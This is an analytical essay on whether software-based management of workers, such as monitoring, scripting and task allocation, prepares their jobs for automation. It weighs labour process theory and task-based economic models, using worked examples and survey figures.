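# Does algorithmic management of workers prepare their jobs for automation?

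## What is claimed, and what would show it to be true?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, wholly or in part. Ride-hail companies use it to match drivers with passengers, warehouse operators use it to send pickers from shelf to shelf, and shops use it to draw up rotas. Some lawyers, economists and journalists argue that it also prepares jobs for automation. They say it leaves employers with simple, separate tasks and detailed records of how workers do them, both of which make the workers easier to replace with machines.

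Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation in Washington, describes AI assistants that listen in on call-centre agents' calls, track their tone, emotion and content, and suggest what the agent should say next. If an agent takes fifty calls a day on 220 days of the year, the employer may end the year with 11,000 recordings of how one person did the work, each with its length, the prompts on the agent's screen and a score for the agent's performance. The employer also has a script, a list of the reasons people ring and a target time for each, which set out what the work consists of. A company that wanted a program to answer those calls might draw on both sets of records, or it might buy a system that someone else built from other material and leave the recordings unused.

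### What the software does

The term "algorithmic management" dates from 2015, when Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used it for the way Uber and Lyft manage drivers without an ordinary employment relationship. The drivers they studied had 15 seconds to accept a trip once it appeared on the phone. Their definition, quoted in *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021), covers "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements that support them.

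*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) divides management into three functions. Direction means specifying what someone must do, in what order and how accurately; employers use software to restrict a worker's choices or to recommend one of them. Evaluation means recording and rating what the worker does. Discipline means rewarding workers or replacing them with other people, not machines. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines algorithmic management more broadly, as the coordination of labour by computer-programmed procedures. A rota program that follows fixed rules therefore counts, even if it contains no AI.

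Software does much more of the managing in some workplaces than in others. Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025) explain in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a review for the EU agency Eurofound, that on digital platforms, where workers get their jobs through an app, it allocates and monitors work in real time with little human involvement, while in ordinary workplaces it mostly assists managers within existing structures. On Wood's scale of automation, "conditional" algorithmic management means that human managers step in when the system prompts them, "high" means that the system runs without them, and "full" means that they cannot intervene. A later review, *Algorithmic Management: From Technology to Politics and Theory*, classes most known cases as conditional and treats ride-hailing as a rare example of high automation. Even the food-delivery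 platforms Deliveroo and Foodora employed dispatchers to watch riders and orders and sort out problems.

The disputed claim is that algorithmic management prepares the jobs of the workers it manages for automation. Algorithmic management is itself a form of automation, because software takes over tasks that managers used to do, such as drawing up a rota. Automation here means that a machine or program takes over a task that a person did. A task is a unit of work that produces part of an output and could in principle go to a different worker or to a machine. A job counts as automated only when machines have taken over all its tasks or the employer has dropped the rest. If a program takes over password resets from a support agent who still handles complaints, it has automated one of the agent's tasks but not the job.

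### How many people work under it

The most widely cited figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about fifteen uses of software, of which four instruct workers, seven monitor them and four evaluate them. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*. The OECD's *AI and work* adds that about 76% of US managers reported ten or more of the fifteen uses, whereas European firms most often had between three and five.

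The seven ways firms monitor workers include tracking their speed, tracking their location, and checking the content or tone of their conversations, calls and emails. About 90% of US firms use at least one. In the US, 55% of firms monitor what workers say and write, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the OECD's trade union advisory committee. European firms monitor working time, finished tasks and work speed more often than location or conversation.

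The OECD attributes these high numbers to a broad definition, under which merely collecting data on workers is enough. A firm also counts as an adopter even if only some of its staff work under the tool. Surveys that ask narrower questions find much lower rates. In a 2024 European survey of more than 41,000 establishments, which Riso and colleagues review, 9% allocated tasks or shifts automatically and 7% used machines or computers to monitor performance or behaviour. Workers' own reports fall in between. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, surveyed 70,316 people across the EU and found that software set the working time of 24% of workers, while only 10% received automated instructions on how to do the work. In the United States, more than two-thirds of workers report electronic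 monitoring and around a third report automated management of their tasks or schedules, according to Equitable Growth (2024).

Whether algorithmic management prepares jobs for automation depends more on the kind of tool used than on how many workers are managed this way. Much of what the surveys count as algorithmic management records little that could be used to train a machine to do the job. For example, 37% of EU workers have their hours recorded digitally, but arrival and departure times contain almost no information about how to do the work, while a year of recorded calls contains a good deal.

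### Two mechanisms inside one claim

Ajunwa, a legal scholar, makes the strongest form of the claim in *AI and Captured Capital* (2025), using "captured capital" to mean data that firms coercively collect from workers and use to automate the workplace and eventually displace them. MIT Technology Review's *Your boss is watching* (2025) argues that the use of worker data in management is "laying the groundwork for the automation of tasks" and even of whole categories of labour. In *Labor as Capital* (2025), the economists Cullen, Li and Li argue more cautiously that surveillance at work generates data that can train AI systems to replicate workers' expertise. Bajgiran, a Harvard law student, asserts that Uber uses the data it collects from drivers to train self-driving vehicles.

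All four emphasize data. An older line of thought, dating back at least to Harry Braverman's writing on work in the 1970s, emphasizes how tasks are structured. The two mechanisms can operate separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The task-structure mechanism starts with fragmentation, in which an employer splits a job into smaller tasks and specifies and assigns each one separately. Each task then has a clear beginning and end and a standard for success, so an engineer can automate it without dealing with the rest of the job. Software that already sends the task to a person and collects the result can send it to a program instead. Kellogg and colleagues describe a pure case in image labelling, where each worker in a large crowd labels a single picture and an algorithm assembles the answers into a dataset. The workers don't need to talk to each other to do their tasks,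 so replacing one of them with a program would disrupt very little.

Whether algorithmic management fragments ordinary jobs in this way is less certain. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite case studies in which it made work easier to standardise and jobs easier to break into smaller tasks, but they present this as a possible effect, along with better information flow and simpler coordination. Martin Krzywdzinski and colleagues studied wearable devices in factories and logistics and found that their effects depended on the workplace. Where labour was the main cost and workers had little bargaining power, the devices brought standardised tasks, fewer decisions for workers and smaller staffs. Where workers had more power, standardisation made the work less intense. In plants full of expensive machinery, employers cared more about having flexible staff who could keep production running.

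In the data mechanism, the records an employer makes while managing people become training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns, and the system then does the work those people did. This doesn't require fragmenting the job. A haulage company that films its drivers to check whether they are paying attention gets footage without dividing driving into smaller tasks. An employer can also fragment a job without collecting such data, for example by scripting every sentence of a call but keeping no recordings.

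Ajunwa's opening examples show how easily this mechanism can be confused with others. Kenyan workers were hired to label harmful text for OpenAI. Studios scanned the bodies of background actors because they wanted the scans themselves. Emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, which became available through a fraud investigation, helped to train language software. In all three cases work became training data, but the data was not originally a tool for managing the workers. That distinction matters a lot when asking whether algorithmic management prepares jobs for automation, though it matters little to Ajunwa's complaint, which is about who owns and profits from the data.

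Management records are also limited in what they contain. Kellogg and colleagues note that cameras, sensors and audio devices can now capture workers' movements and speech, and that employers use them to check whether people keep to a routine. Such records may show that a picker was slow at a certain shelf without showing what the picker's hands were doing there. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues add that a system can track only what someone has found a way to encode, so some of the work goes unrecorded.

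### How strong a claim?

"Preparing" a job for automation can mean at least three things. It may mean only that monitoring tends to arrive before machines do. Even if that were true everywhere, it would give no reason to think that less monitoring would lead to less automation. It may also mean that the divided tasks or the records help machines arrive sooner, cost less or work better. Cullen and colleagues make this kind of claim when they write "can train". Or it may mean that algorithmic management systematically leads to automation, so that people who work under it should expect to lose their jobs to machines. Ajunwa comes close to this when she writes that worker data "drives the automation of workplaces".

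If machines later took over most closely monitored occupations and few others, that would do little to show that monitoring contributed, because repetitive work may lead to both monitoring and automation. A task that someone does the same way two hundred times a day is easy to count, time and compare between workers, and it is also easy to build a machine for. In the European surveys, clerical workers and machine operators report the most algorithmic management, and managers and professionals the least, which is consistent with this explanation. If machines take over clerical work first, the monitoring may have contributed or may have played no part.

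Employers also monitor workers for reasons unrelated to replacing them. About 35% of workers in European financial services and 31% in transport say that a computer program monitors their performance. Riso and colleagues suggest that regulation may partly explain this, since banks have to prevent insider trading and transport firms have to keep drivers and passengers safe. Automation can also lead to monitoring, when a firm that has installed machines starts tracking the remaining staff to fit their work around the equipment. A fairer test would compare equally repetitive jobs, some monitored and some not, to see which were automated first.

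Economists are well placed to make such comparisons but have mostly studied other things. They usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each more or less open to automation. *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, points out that this approach leaves out how managers run the work. Without such comparisons, the best course is to follow particular industries closely and ask the same four questions about each mechanism.

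| Test | Task-structure mechanism | Data mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Did managers use software to divide and standardise the work before the machine arrived? | Did the employer gather the records before developers built the machine? |
| Use | Did the machine take over the tasks as management had drawn them? | Did developers train the machine on those records? |
| Need | Would automation have stalled if the job had stayed whole? | Would it have stalled without those records? |
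| Generality | Does the same sequence recur across industries? | Do management records feed machines across industries? |

The order of events is the easiest evidence to check, but also the easiest to misread. Call centres had electronic performance monitoring in the 1990s, and scripts can be used without a computer. If the work was already divided into separate tasks when the software was introduced, the software did not cause that division.

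Showing that developers used the data or task divisions of managed work to build a machine requires evidence linking the two, such as a company's account of its training data or a design that copies the existing division of tasks. Many machines have no such link. A washing machine does not reproduce a laundress's movements at the washboard, and a detailed film of those movements would have been little help to its inventor.

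Whether the records were needed is the hardest part to show, because it depends on what would have happened without them. The best evidence comes from comparing rival firms. If one firm built the machine from its workers' records and another built an equally good one from public text, simulation or a few paid demonstrators, the records were only a convenience. If every firm without them failed, they were more than that. The middle version of the claim can hold even if the records weren't indispensable, because they may still have saved years. The systematic version requires both that the records were needed and that the pattern is general. A single industry in which management records trained the machines would show that this can happen, but not whether a nurse, a picker or a call-centre agent should expect it.

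## Why does labour process theory expect divided and controlled work to be mechanised?

Labour process theory, a tradition running from Karl Marx to the American writer Harry Braverman, explains workplace technology by employers' need to control how workers do their work. It contains the oldest and fullest version of the task-structure mechanism. In this account, employers divide skilled work into simple operations because that makes labour cheaper and easier to command, and an operation simple enough for any worker may also be simple enough for a machine. Braverman assembled the argument in the 1970s, but parts of it go back to 1776.

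### Who invents the machine?

In 1776 Adam Smith described a pin workshop in *The Wealth of Nations*. One man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, and so on through about eighteen operations. In *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour?*, Tinel (2013) sums up the advantages Smith saw in dividing the work: workers become more dexterous, they lose less time moving between tasks, and specialisation encourages the invention of machines.

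Smith did not consistently describe workers as inventive. John Bellamy Foster, in his introduction to a later edition of Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), quotes Smith as saying that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations "has no occasion to exert his understanding" and loses the habit of invention. If that is right, dividing the work should leave fewer inventors among the workers.

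In *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the English mathematician Charles Babbage distinguished inventing tools from inventing machines. A workman who does nothing but cut metal on a lathe will notice that one angle gives the cleanest cut, and will naturally think of fixing the tool at that angle. He may then think of using a screw to move the tool slowly along the metal. But combining many such tools into one machine, driven by one source of power, takes someone who knows machinery in general and can make mechanical drawings. Babbage suspected that many early manufactures failed partly because they lacked such people. On his account, workers don't have to invent the machine themselves, because someone else can copy their work once it is divided into small enough pieces.

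Babbage also gives an example in which the size of the market matters more than the division of labour. The Navy Board asked the engineer Henry Maudslay for iron tanks, each with 1,680 rivet holes. Punching the holes in a trial tank with hand presses cost seven shillings. When the Board agreed to order two thousand tanks, Maudslay built special tools that cut the cost to ninepence a tank. A large order makes it worthwhile both to build machines and to divide the work, so the two may appear together without one causing the other.

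### What splitting a job does to the wage bill

Babbage thought that earlier writers had missed the main reason for dividing labour. He argued that the gain in dexterity mostly wears off within three or four years, but the saving in wages lasts. A person who makes the whole article must be skilled enough for the hardest step and strong enough for the heaviest, and the employer pays for both all day. An employer who splits the work can buy each kind of labour separately, in the amount each step needs. Braverman later named this the Babbage principle.

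Suppose a batch of kitchen knives takes ten hours to make. Hardening the steel requires a craftsman who earns £30 an hour, while people who can only grind earn £20 and people who can only polish and pack earn £14.

| Operation | Hours | Wage for that skill alone | Cost if the craftsman does it all | Cost after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 2 | £30 | £60 | £60 |
| Grinding | 3 | £20 | £90 | £60 |
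| Polishing and packing | 5 | £14 | £150 | £70 |
| Whole batch | 10 | | £300 | £190 |

The employer saves £110 a batch, or 37%, although nobody works any faster. The saving depends on volume, because the workshop needs enough work to keep two hardeners, three grinders and five polishers busy. Wages may then fall further. Babbage notes that many trades expected an apprentice to train for five or seven years, but a child who learns a single step in making a needle is soon useful. More parents therefore send their children into the trade, and the extra workers push wages down.

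Suppose that someone offers the workshop a polishing machine that costs £100 a batch to run, including its purchase price. Before the split, the machine would free five hours of the craftsman's time, worth £150, so the employer should buy it. After the split, it would replace only £70 of labour, so the employer should not. Dividing the work therefore makes mechanisation more likely only if it also makes the machine much cheaper, in this example less than £70 a batch. That could happen if the polishers now do exactly the same thing to every knife and an engineer can design for that alone.

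Employers divide work to make labour cheap, which is a difficulty for labour process theory because cheap labour is one of the best reasons not to buy a machine.

### Marx's two routes to the machine

Marx adopted much of Babbage's argument and turned it into a history. In Tinel's reconstruction, employers first gathered craftsmen under one roof but left them in control of their trades, so the employers' power rested only on the craftsmen's need for wages. Employers then divided the trades until each worker performed a narrow range of operations with specialised tools, and knowledge of the whole process existed only at the level of the workshop. Machinery came after that. In a passage from the *Grundrisse* quoted in Pasquinelli's *Vectors for Workers* (2025), Marx wrote that the division of labour "gradually transforms the workers' operations into more and more mechanical ones", until a mechanism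 can take the workers' place.

Marx is more careful in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, where he agrees with Babbage "in one sense" but adds that machinery "by no means always" grows out of divided handwork. His counterexample is spinning. At the old wheel, the spinner supplied the power by foot and picked and twisted the wool into thread by hand. Inventors mechanised this handwork although it had never been divided among several workers. The number of spindles on one machine eventually rose from 6 to 1,800, and the worker was left to mend broken threads. Marx's example of machinery that did grow out of divided labour is the building of machines by other machines, which grew out of workshops with a very thorough division of labour.

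He also held that the transformation of industry began with spinning and weaving, and that machines built by other machines came later. If so, the most famous case of mechanisation skipped the step that later writers treat as normal. Statistics on nineteenth-century factories should show whether spinning was an exception.

Employers may also have divided work for reasons that don't make it easier to mechanise. The economist Stephen Marglin argued in 1974 that merchants who supplied materials to people working at home gave each of them only part of a product to make, so that none of them could sell a finished article without the merchant. He gave the example of a friend who worked for a master sandal-maker and learned everything about the trade except how to buy leather. Tinel objects that the first craftsmen to work for capitalists already knew their whole trade, and accepted wages because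 they had no money for materials or to live on until their goods were sold. But if Marglin is even partly right, employers sometimes divide tasks to keep workers dependent, and there is no reason why those divisions should suit a machine designer.

### From Taylor's instructions to Braverman's theory

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer of the early twentieth century, wanted managers to know more about the work than the workers did. In passages that Pasquinelli quotes, he says that managers should gather the workmen's traditional knowledge, classify it and reduce it to rules and formulae. He wanted "all possible brain work" to move from the shop to a planning department. He also wanted managers to plan each man's work at least a day ahead and, in most cases, give him written instructions on the task and how to do it.

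Braverman saw in Taylor the general logic of capitalist management. An employer who hires someone for a day buys their ability to work, but how much work gets done depends partly on the worker. Braverman concluded that employers have to take control of the labour process from workers. They do so by separating conception, which is deciding how to do the work, from execution. Workers who only carry out the work need less training, can be paid less and are easier to replace. Carter adds in *Defending Marx and Braverman* that, on Braverman's account, employers use science and technology to the same end.

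Once the planning department has written down every step of a job, an engineer has something like a specification for a machine to do it. An employer who is struggling for control also has a motive besides cost to replace workers, who can slow down in protest. Pasquinelli notes that Marx called machinery "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes".

The weak point in this argument is that Taylor's managers wrote their instruction sheets for people, who can fill in what the sheets leave out. "Take a casting from the bin" is enough for almost any adult, but it gives an engineer little help in building a hand that can find the casting, grip it and turn it the right way up. Much of what is left out is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Taylor's methods remove the knowledge that distinguishes a craftsman from a beginner, but the work still depends on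 what the beginner already knows, which may be the harder part to mechanise.

### Do employers need that much control?

Other sociologists doubted that employers had to control work as tightly as Braverman thought. Michael Burawoy worked in an American factory that paid by the piece, where the operators played a game they called "making out". Minotakis (2026) recounts in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* that each operator picked a target above the standard output. Some were happy with 125% of the standard, while others sulked if they missed 140%, which everyone recognised as the ceiling. Foremen helped operators reach their targets. The operators had real choices, and making those choices led them to accept the system they worked under. Burawoy concluded that postwar employers relied mainly on consent, with coercion in the background.

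Andrew Friedman contrasted direct control, meaning close supervision and strict discipline, with "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers some leeway in the hope of winning their loyalty. Richard Edwards distinguished technical control, which is built into machinery, from bureaucratic control, which works through job grades, rewards and sanctions. An employer who gets enough out of workers by leaving them discretion has less reason to divide their jobs, so the division that the theory expects to lead to mechanisation is less likely to happen.

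Carter replies that Braverman described a tendency, which his critics have mistaken for a law. Braverman wrote that capital achieves full control "only within definite limits and unevenly among industries", and he deliberately left workers' attitudes out of the book. Carter also thinks that later events count against Edwards, since employers have brought Taylor's methods into call centres, tax offices and much professional work. Minotakis makes a similar point about Burawoy, who later admitted that he had not foreseen the political attack on American unions in the 1980s. Delivery riders still play games with the app, such as guessing where to wait or how many orders they can refuse, but they play without knowing the rules. Minotakis thinks algorithmic management brings back coercion and further separates conception from execution.

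These replies answer the charge that Braverman ignored variety, but they make his theory harder to test. Paul Thompson, who led the later development of the field, went to the other extreme. He held that competition forces employers to keep changing production but does not dictate how they use skill, so they may deskill workers or give them more discretion at any moment. Carter reasonably objects that this leaves competition with hardly any influence on how people work. But a tendency that can be blocked anywhere is of little use in predicting what will happen to a particular call centre unless we can say what blocks it.

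Knowledge may move away from workers even when managers do not seek control. In the case Krzywdzinski (2024) examined in *Between control and participation*, managers did not set out to build a surveillance regime, but the algorithmic system still centralised knowledge and left workers with less power.

### The machine as a copy of the workplace

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli makes a bolder claim than Braverman's, that the way people organise work provides the design for the machine. He calls this the labour theory of automation. In Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini's *AI at Work* (2024), he contrasts it with two rival theories. One holds that technology develops by its own logic and that firms pick whatever is profitable. The other explains automation by conflict with workers.

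His best example is Babbage's calculating engine. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had applied Smith's division of labour to the calculation of logarithmic tables, using the method of differences. In a table of squares, for example, 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and those gaps grow by 2 each time. The next gap is therefore 9, so the next square is 16 + 9 = 25. Someone who can only add can continue the table without knowing what a square is, and a set of gears can do the same additions. Babbage used this series to explain the first model of his engine, in a chapter on the division of mental labour.

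People divided the work first, and Babbage then built their procedure into his machine, so the case passes the tests of order and use. It does not show that he needed de Prony's workforce, because the mathematics had already reduced the problem to additions and he might have started from that.

In his 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli adds what he calls a metric theory, in which employers divide work, the division gives them a way to measure it, and the methods of measurement then suggest designs for new machines. His example is the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, the Perceptron, in the 1950s with statistical methods borrowed from psychological testing. This would be a third way for management to make automation easier, besides simplifying tasks and producing training data. But Rosenblatt borrowed a testing technique, not the tasks of a managed workforce, so the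 example gives little evidence about whether tracking a picker helps to build a robot that picks.

Pasquinelli also argues in the lecture that "microtasks are what AI models extract and microtasks are what they automate". His evidence includes the workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform who helped to make ImageNet, a large dataset for image recognition. But the dataset's builders created these small tasks to get training data. Pasquinelli also writes that "all knowledge is a division of labour at large". Under a definition this broad, every AI system confirms the theory, because they all draw on something that people know. Evidence can settle only the narrower question of whether machines take over tasks as managers had defined them.

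### What happened in four German companies

*Cybernetic proletarianization* (Schaupp, 2021) applies the theory to workplaces run by software. Simon Schaupp worked on an assembly line at an engineering company and as a bicycle courier, joined works council meetings at a chemical manufacturer and an online retailer, and carried out 55 interviews, half of them at other companies.

Much of what he found resembles what Braverman described. Screens at the engineering company's assembly stations showed workers each step in words and pictures and timed them to a tenth of a second. The company told its skilled assemblers to write the instructions clearly enough for "any random person from the street" to follow. At the retailer, hand-held scanners helped cut on-the-job training to a day and a half.

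Schaupp also found what he calls data-based automation. The retailer used data on its warehouse workers' movements to automate picking with transport robots. At another company, managers tracked the people who drove vehicles around the factory, and developers used the same data to build an AI system meant to replace them. These are direct examples of the data mechanism, but Schaupp mentions them only briefly and doesn't show how much the data contributed or whether the developers could have automated the work without it.

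Automation played only a minor part in these companies' plans. One manager explained that the firm had automated in the past "because our employees are too expensive". Now he could have cheaper workers do the job by hand, guided by software. The owner of the knife workshop turns down the polishing machine for the same reason. The legal scholar Brishen Rogers has made a related argument about American employers.

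Schaupp explains both outcomes with Marx's idea that capitalism expels workers from production through machinery and faster work, then draws them back in elsewhere on worse terms. Up to 70% of staff in some of the retailer's warehouses were migrants, many of them refugees, and employment in German logistics rose by 18.8% between 2012 and 2016 even as the sector automated. *The Automation of Management and the Multiplication of Labor* reports that its author rode for a delivery platform for six months and in that time had two phone calls and a few partly automated chats with the company. The app allowed the platform to take on a very mixed workforce with almost no training.

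This makes the theory richer but harder to test, because both automation and a return to manual work would confirm it. It therefore needs to predict when each will happen. The knife workshop suggests one answer, that the outcome depends on whether the software lowers the cost of the machine faster than the cost of the worker.

### Is algorithmic management a kind of Taylorism?

Much of this argument rests on a comparison with Taylor, which the sociologists Stark and Vanden Broeck reject in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*. They argue that Taylor saw people as programmable machines, whereas algorithmic management is based on the idea that machines can learn. Taylor's engineers standardised the movements of workers inside a factory, under a chain of supervisors. A platform instead collects ratings from customers, who are neither its employees nor its managers. As they define it, algorithmic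 management draws in people and assets wherever they are, and they think it is a mistake to treat it as only the supervision of labour.

They give the example of John Deere, whose farm machines collect metre-by-metre data on soil and yields as the farmer works. The company's system can use this data to adjust the spacing and depth of seeds at the next planting. The data improves an automated system even though nobody has divided the farmer's job into small tasks and the farmer doesn't work for John Deere. If platforms mostly work like this, the task-structure mechanism is less relevant to them than Braverman's followers suppose, while the data mechanism still applies and may even be stronger.

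The disagreement is partly about terms. Stark and Vanden Broeck use "algorithmic management" for the handling of customers and suppliers as well as workers, and they accept that Amazon still practises scientific management in its distribution centres. Schaupp, on the other side, agrees that the companies he studied had moved beyond Taylor's fixed standards, because their systems show workers their own speed and leave them to "tune themselves". But the same systems also gave workers instructions for each step, and managers valued the systems for making skilled workers unnecessary. The comparison with Taylor is therefore fairly accurate for warehouses and assembly lines.

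### What would count against the theory

Labour process theory predicts that if two workplaces make the same thing for markets of similar size, one that has divided and scripted the work will mechanise before one that has left it whole. It also predicts that the machines will take over operations managers had already marked out. It would count against the theory if workplaces that left the job whole mechanised just as soon, or if engineers regularly ignored the existing tasks and started from the product, much as Marx thought engineers in spinning had started from the old hand tools. A long record of divided work staying manual because wages were low would also count against it.

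The claim about control needs a different test, because an employer who wants to save money and one who wants to weaken a union may buy the same machine. It can be tested where employers had to choose between a cheaper machine that left skilled workers in charge and a more expensive one that didn't. If they chose the more expensive one, cost alone cannot explain the decision. The best-known possible example is the choice American manufacturers faced after the Second World War between machine tools that engineers programmed and "record-playback" tools that repeated a machinist's own movements.

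## What decides whether a task is automated in economic models?

In most economic models of automation, an employer gives a task to a machine if the machine can do it and would cost less than a worker. The employer in these models wants to keep costs down and doesn't value control over workers for its own sake. The owner of the knife workshop followed this rule when turning down the polishing machine.

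Economists built the task-based model in stages. In Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), firms replace labour with machinery only where wages are high enough to justify the expense. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which tasks a computer could take over at all. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) added the invention of new tasks for people.

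### The inequality

A task-based model treats output as the result of many tasks, each of which the employer assigns to labour or to capital, meaning machines and software. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, write the cost condition for automation as an inequality. With only one kind of worker, it becomes:

*w* / γ > *R* / φ

Here *w* is the hourly wage and γ is how much of the task a worker completes in an hour. *R* is the hourly cost of a machine and φ is how much of the task it completes in an hour. Each side is therefore the cost of one unit of the task. A polisher who earns £14 an hour and finishes a fifth of a batch an hour costs 14 / 0.2 = £70 a batch, so the workshop's £100 machine isn't worth buying. The comparison matters only for tasks that machines can do, because the employer needs a worker for any other task, whatever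 the wage.

When machines take over a task, the people who did it lose their share of the income it produces, which economists call displacement. But output also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it and employers may need more labour for the remaining tasks, which is called the productivity effect. Autor and Thompson (2025) note in *Expertise* that wages may rise or fall as a result.

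Acemoglu and Restrepo add that automation lowers the cost of producing things with labour. As in the knife workshop, this discourages further automation. It also makes it more profitable to invent new tasks for people. In a 2018 research brief with the same title, they call this a powerful force towards balanced growth, but don't claim that it guarantees such growth.

### From written rules to examples

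Autor, Levy and Murnane divided work into routine and non-routine tasks. They called a task routine if someone could write it down as rules for a machine to follow. Reconciling a bank statement with a ledger is routine because the rule is to compare the entries and flag any that don't match. Autor and Thompson list it among the tasks of accounting clerks that employers moved into computer code over the past 40 years. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were not routine in this sense in 2003, though most adults can do both.

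Autor later called this difficulty Polanyi's paradox, after the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver may see that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb without being able to state the rule behind that judgement, so a programmer has no rule to code. Taylor's instruction sheets left out this same tacit knowledge.

Machine learning lets developers automate some tasks without writing down the rules. They can collect examples of what people did and train a system to do the same, or let the system make its own attempts, score them and train it to score higher. Machines trained on examples now read cheques and drive cars. Whether a task can be automated now depends on whether someone can demonstrate it or tell a good result from a bad one, rather than on whether someone can write it down. Deciding whether to close a factory is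 hard for a system to learn either way, because a firm rarely makes that decision and may wait years to find out whether it was right.

The shift from written rules to systems that learn from examples changes what a manager might do to make automation easier. A call script was a useful start when programmers needed rules, but a year of unscripted calls may be more useful for a system that learns from examples, provided the employer kept the recordings and knows which calls went well.

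Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build this into the machine's side of the inequality. If a machine learns only from data on its own task, its productivity is:

φ = *f* × *D*^η

*D* is the amount of data, *f* measures how useful data is for the task, and η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to more data diminish. If η is 0.5, it takes four times as much data to double φ and halve the machine's cost. A machine that cost £100 a batch would then undercut the £70 polisher once its data had slightly more than doubled. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, labour "trains its own replacement" because every unit of output adds to the data, so workers help build the stock that eventually makes the machine cheaper than they are.

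The model expresses the data mechanism mathematically, but it assumes much of what the mechanism's supporters need to show. It assumes that work produces data whether or not anyone records it. The model could represent an employer's decision to install cameras only through *f*, which the economists say can also stand for how quickly a task yields data. They acknowledge that for tasks AI cannot yet do, companies hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data separately. They suggest that better workplace surveillance may also help with such tasks. In the fuller version of the model, data from one task can improve machines at another, so a worker may be replaced by a machine trained on records from a different trade.

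### What the basic model takes as given

In the standard model, the economist lists the tasks in advance and specifies which of them machines can do. Farboodi and colleagues point out that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's version, the set of automatable tasks changes only when technology changes, and the model does not explain what changes technology. Nothing a manager does to the work can make a task automatable. The model can explain why a firm automates polishing and leaves hardening to a craftsman, but not whether splitting the knife-maker's job made polishing easier to automate, because it starts with the job already split.

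Althoff and Reichardt come closer to Braverman's subject by modeling "simplification", technological change that lowers the skill a task requires. Software that tells a new warehouse picker where to walk would be an example. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%, mainly because simplification lets less skilled people compete for better jobs.

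Simplification makes low-paid workers more productive, which lowers the cost of labour, but it doesn't change which tasks can be automated. By the inequality, deskilling therefore weakens the case for using a machine. A follower of Braverman would object that simplification also makes tasks easier to automate. The objection is fair, because Althoff and Reichardt treat simplification and automation as separate changes and don't allow for one leading to the other.

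### Letting the division of work matter

A model can answer this objection only if the machine's cost depends on how the employer divides the work. Combemale, Ales and colleagues (2021) build such a model in *How It's Made*. In their model, the employer chooses how much work to put into each task, how fast to run it, and whether to give it to a person or a machine. More problems can come up in a longer task. A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve the easier ones too, but each extra problem adds to what a machine must be able to do.

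Suppose a piece of work involves nine problems, each with a random difficulty between 0 and 1, and that the person doing it is a perfect generalist while the machine is a perfect specialist. The person needs only enough ability for the hardest problem, which is 0.9 on average, while the machine needs enough for all nine added together, or 4.5. If the employer splits the work into nine tasks with one problem each, both need an average of 0.5 per task. The split reduces the ability the person needs by less than half and the ability the machine needs by eight-ninths. This example is a precise version of the task-structure mechanism and a good argument for it.

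But splitting work also adds handoffs between workers or machines, which take time and lead to errors. In the semiconductor production that Combemale and colleagues studied, loading and unloading machines alone accounted for more than 10% of the cost of many steps. A very short task may also leave an expensive machine idle for much of the day, and a machine is harder than a person to move to other work.

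In this model, employers therefore automate nothing at low volumes. At medium volumes they automate tasks of medium length, because long ones require too much versatility and short ones don't keep a machine busy. At high volumes people do only the longest tasks. A workshop that divides its work very finely but sells little would stay manual.

Combemale and colleagues describe machine learning as more versatile than older machinery and easier to share among tasks. Easier sharing makes very short tasks easier to automate, while versatility makes the division of work less important, because dividing the work helps a versatile machine less. If AI systems continue to become more general, this argument for the task-structure mechanism will apply less to them than it did to older machinery.

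New technology may also undo an existing division of labour. *Not all Technological Change is Equal* (Combemale, Whitefoot and colleagues, 2021) describes consolidation, in which separate tasks for low-skilled and high-skilled workers merge into a single task that needs medium skill and can't be divided. In that case, no machine takes over the tasks as managers had defined them.

### Jobs that are hard to take apart

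Employers cannot always separate the tasks a machine could do from the rest of the job. Autor and Thompson point out that most professional workers file their own travel claims because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. In their model, everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that remain after automation. Pay and employment then depend on whether automation removed the expert tasks or the simple ones.

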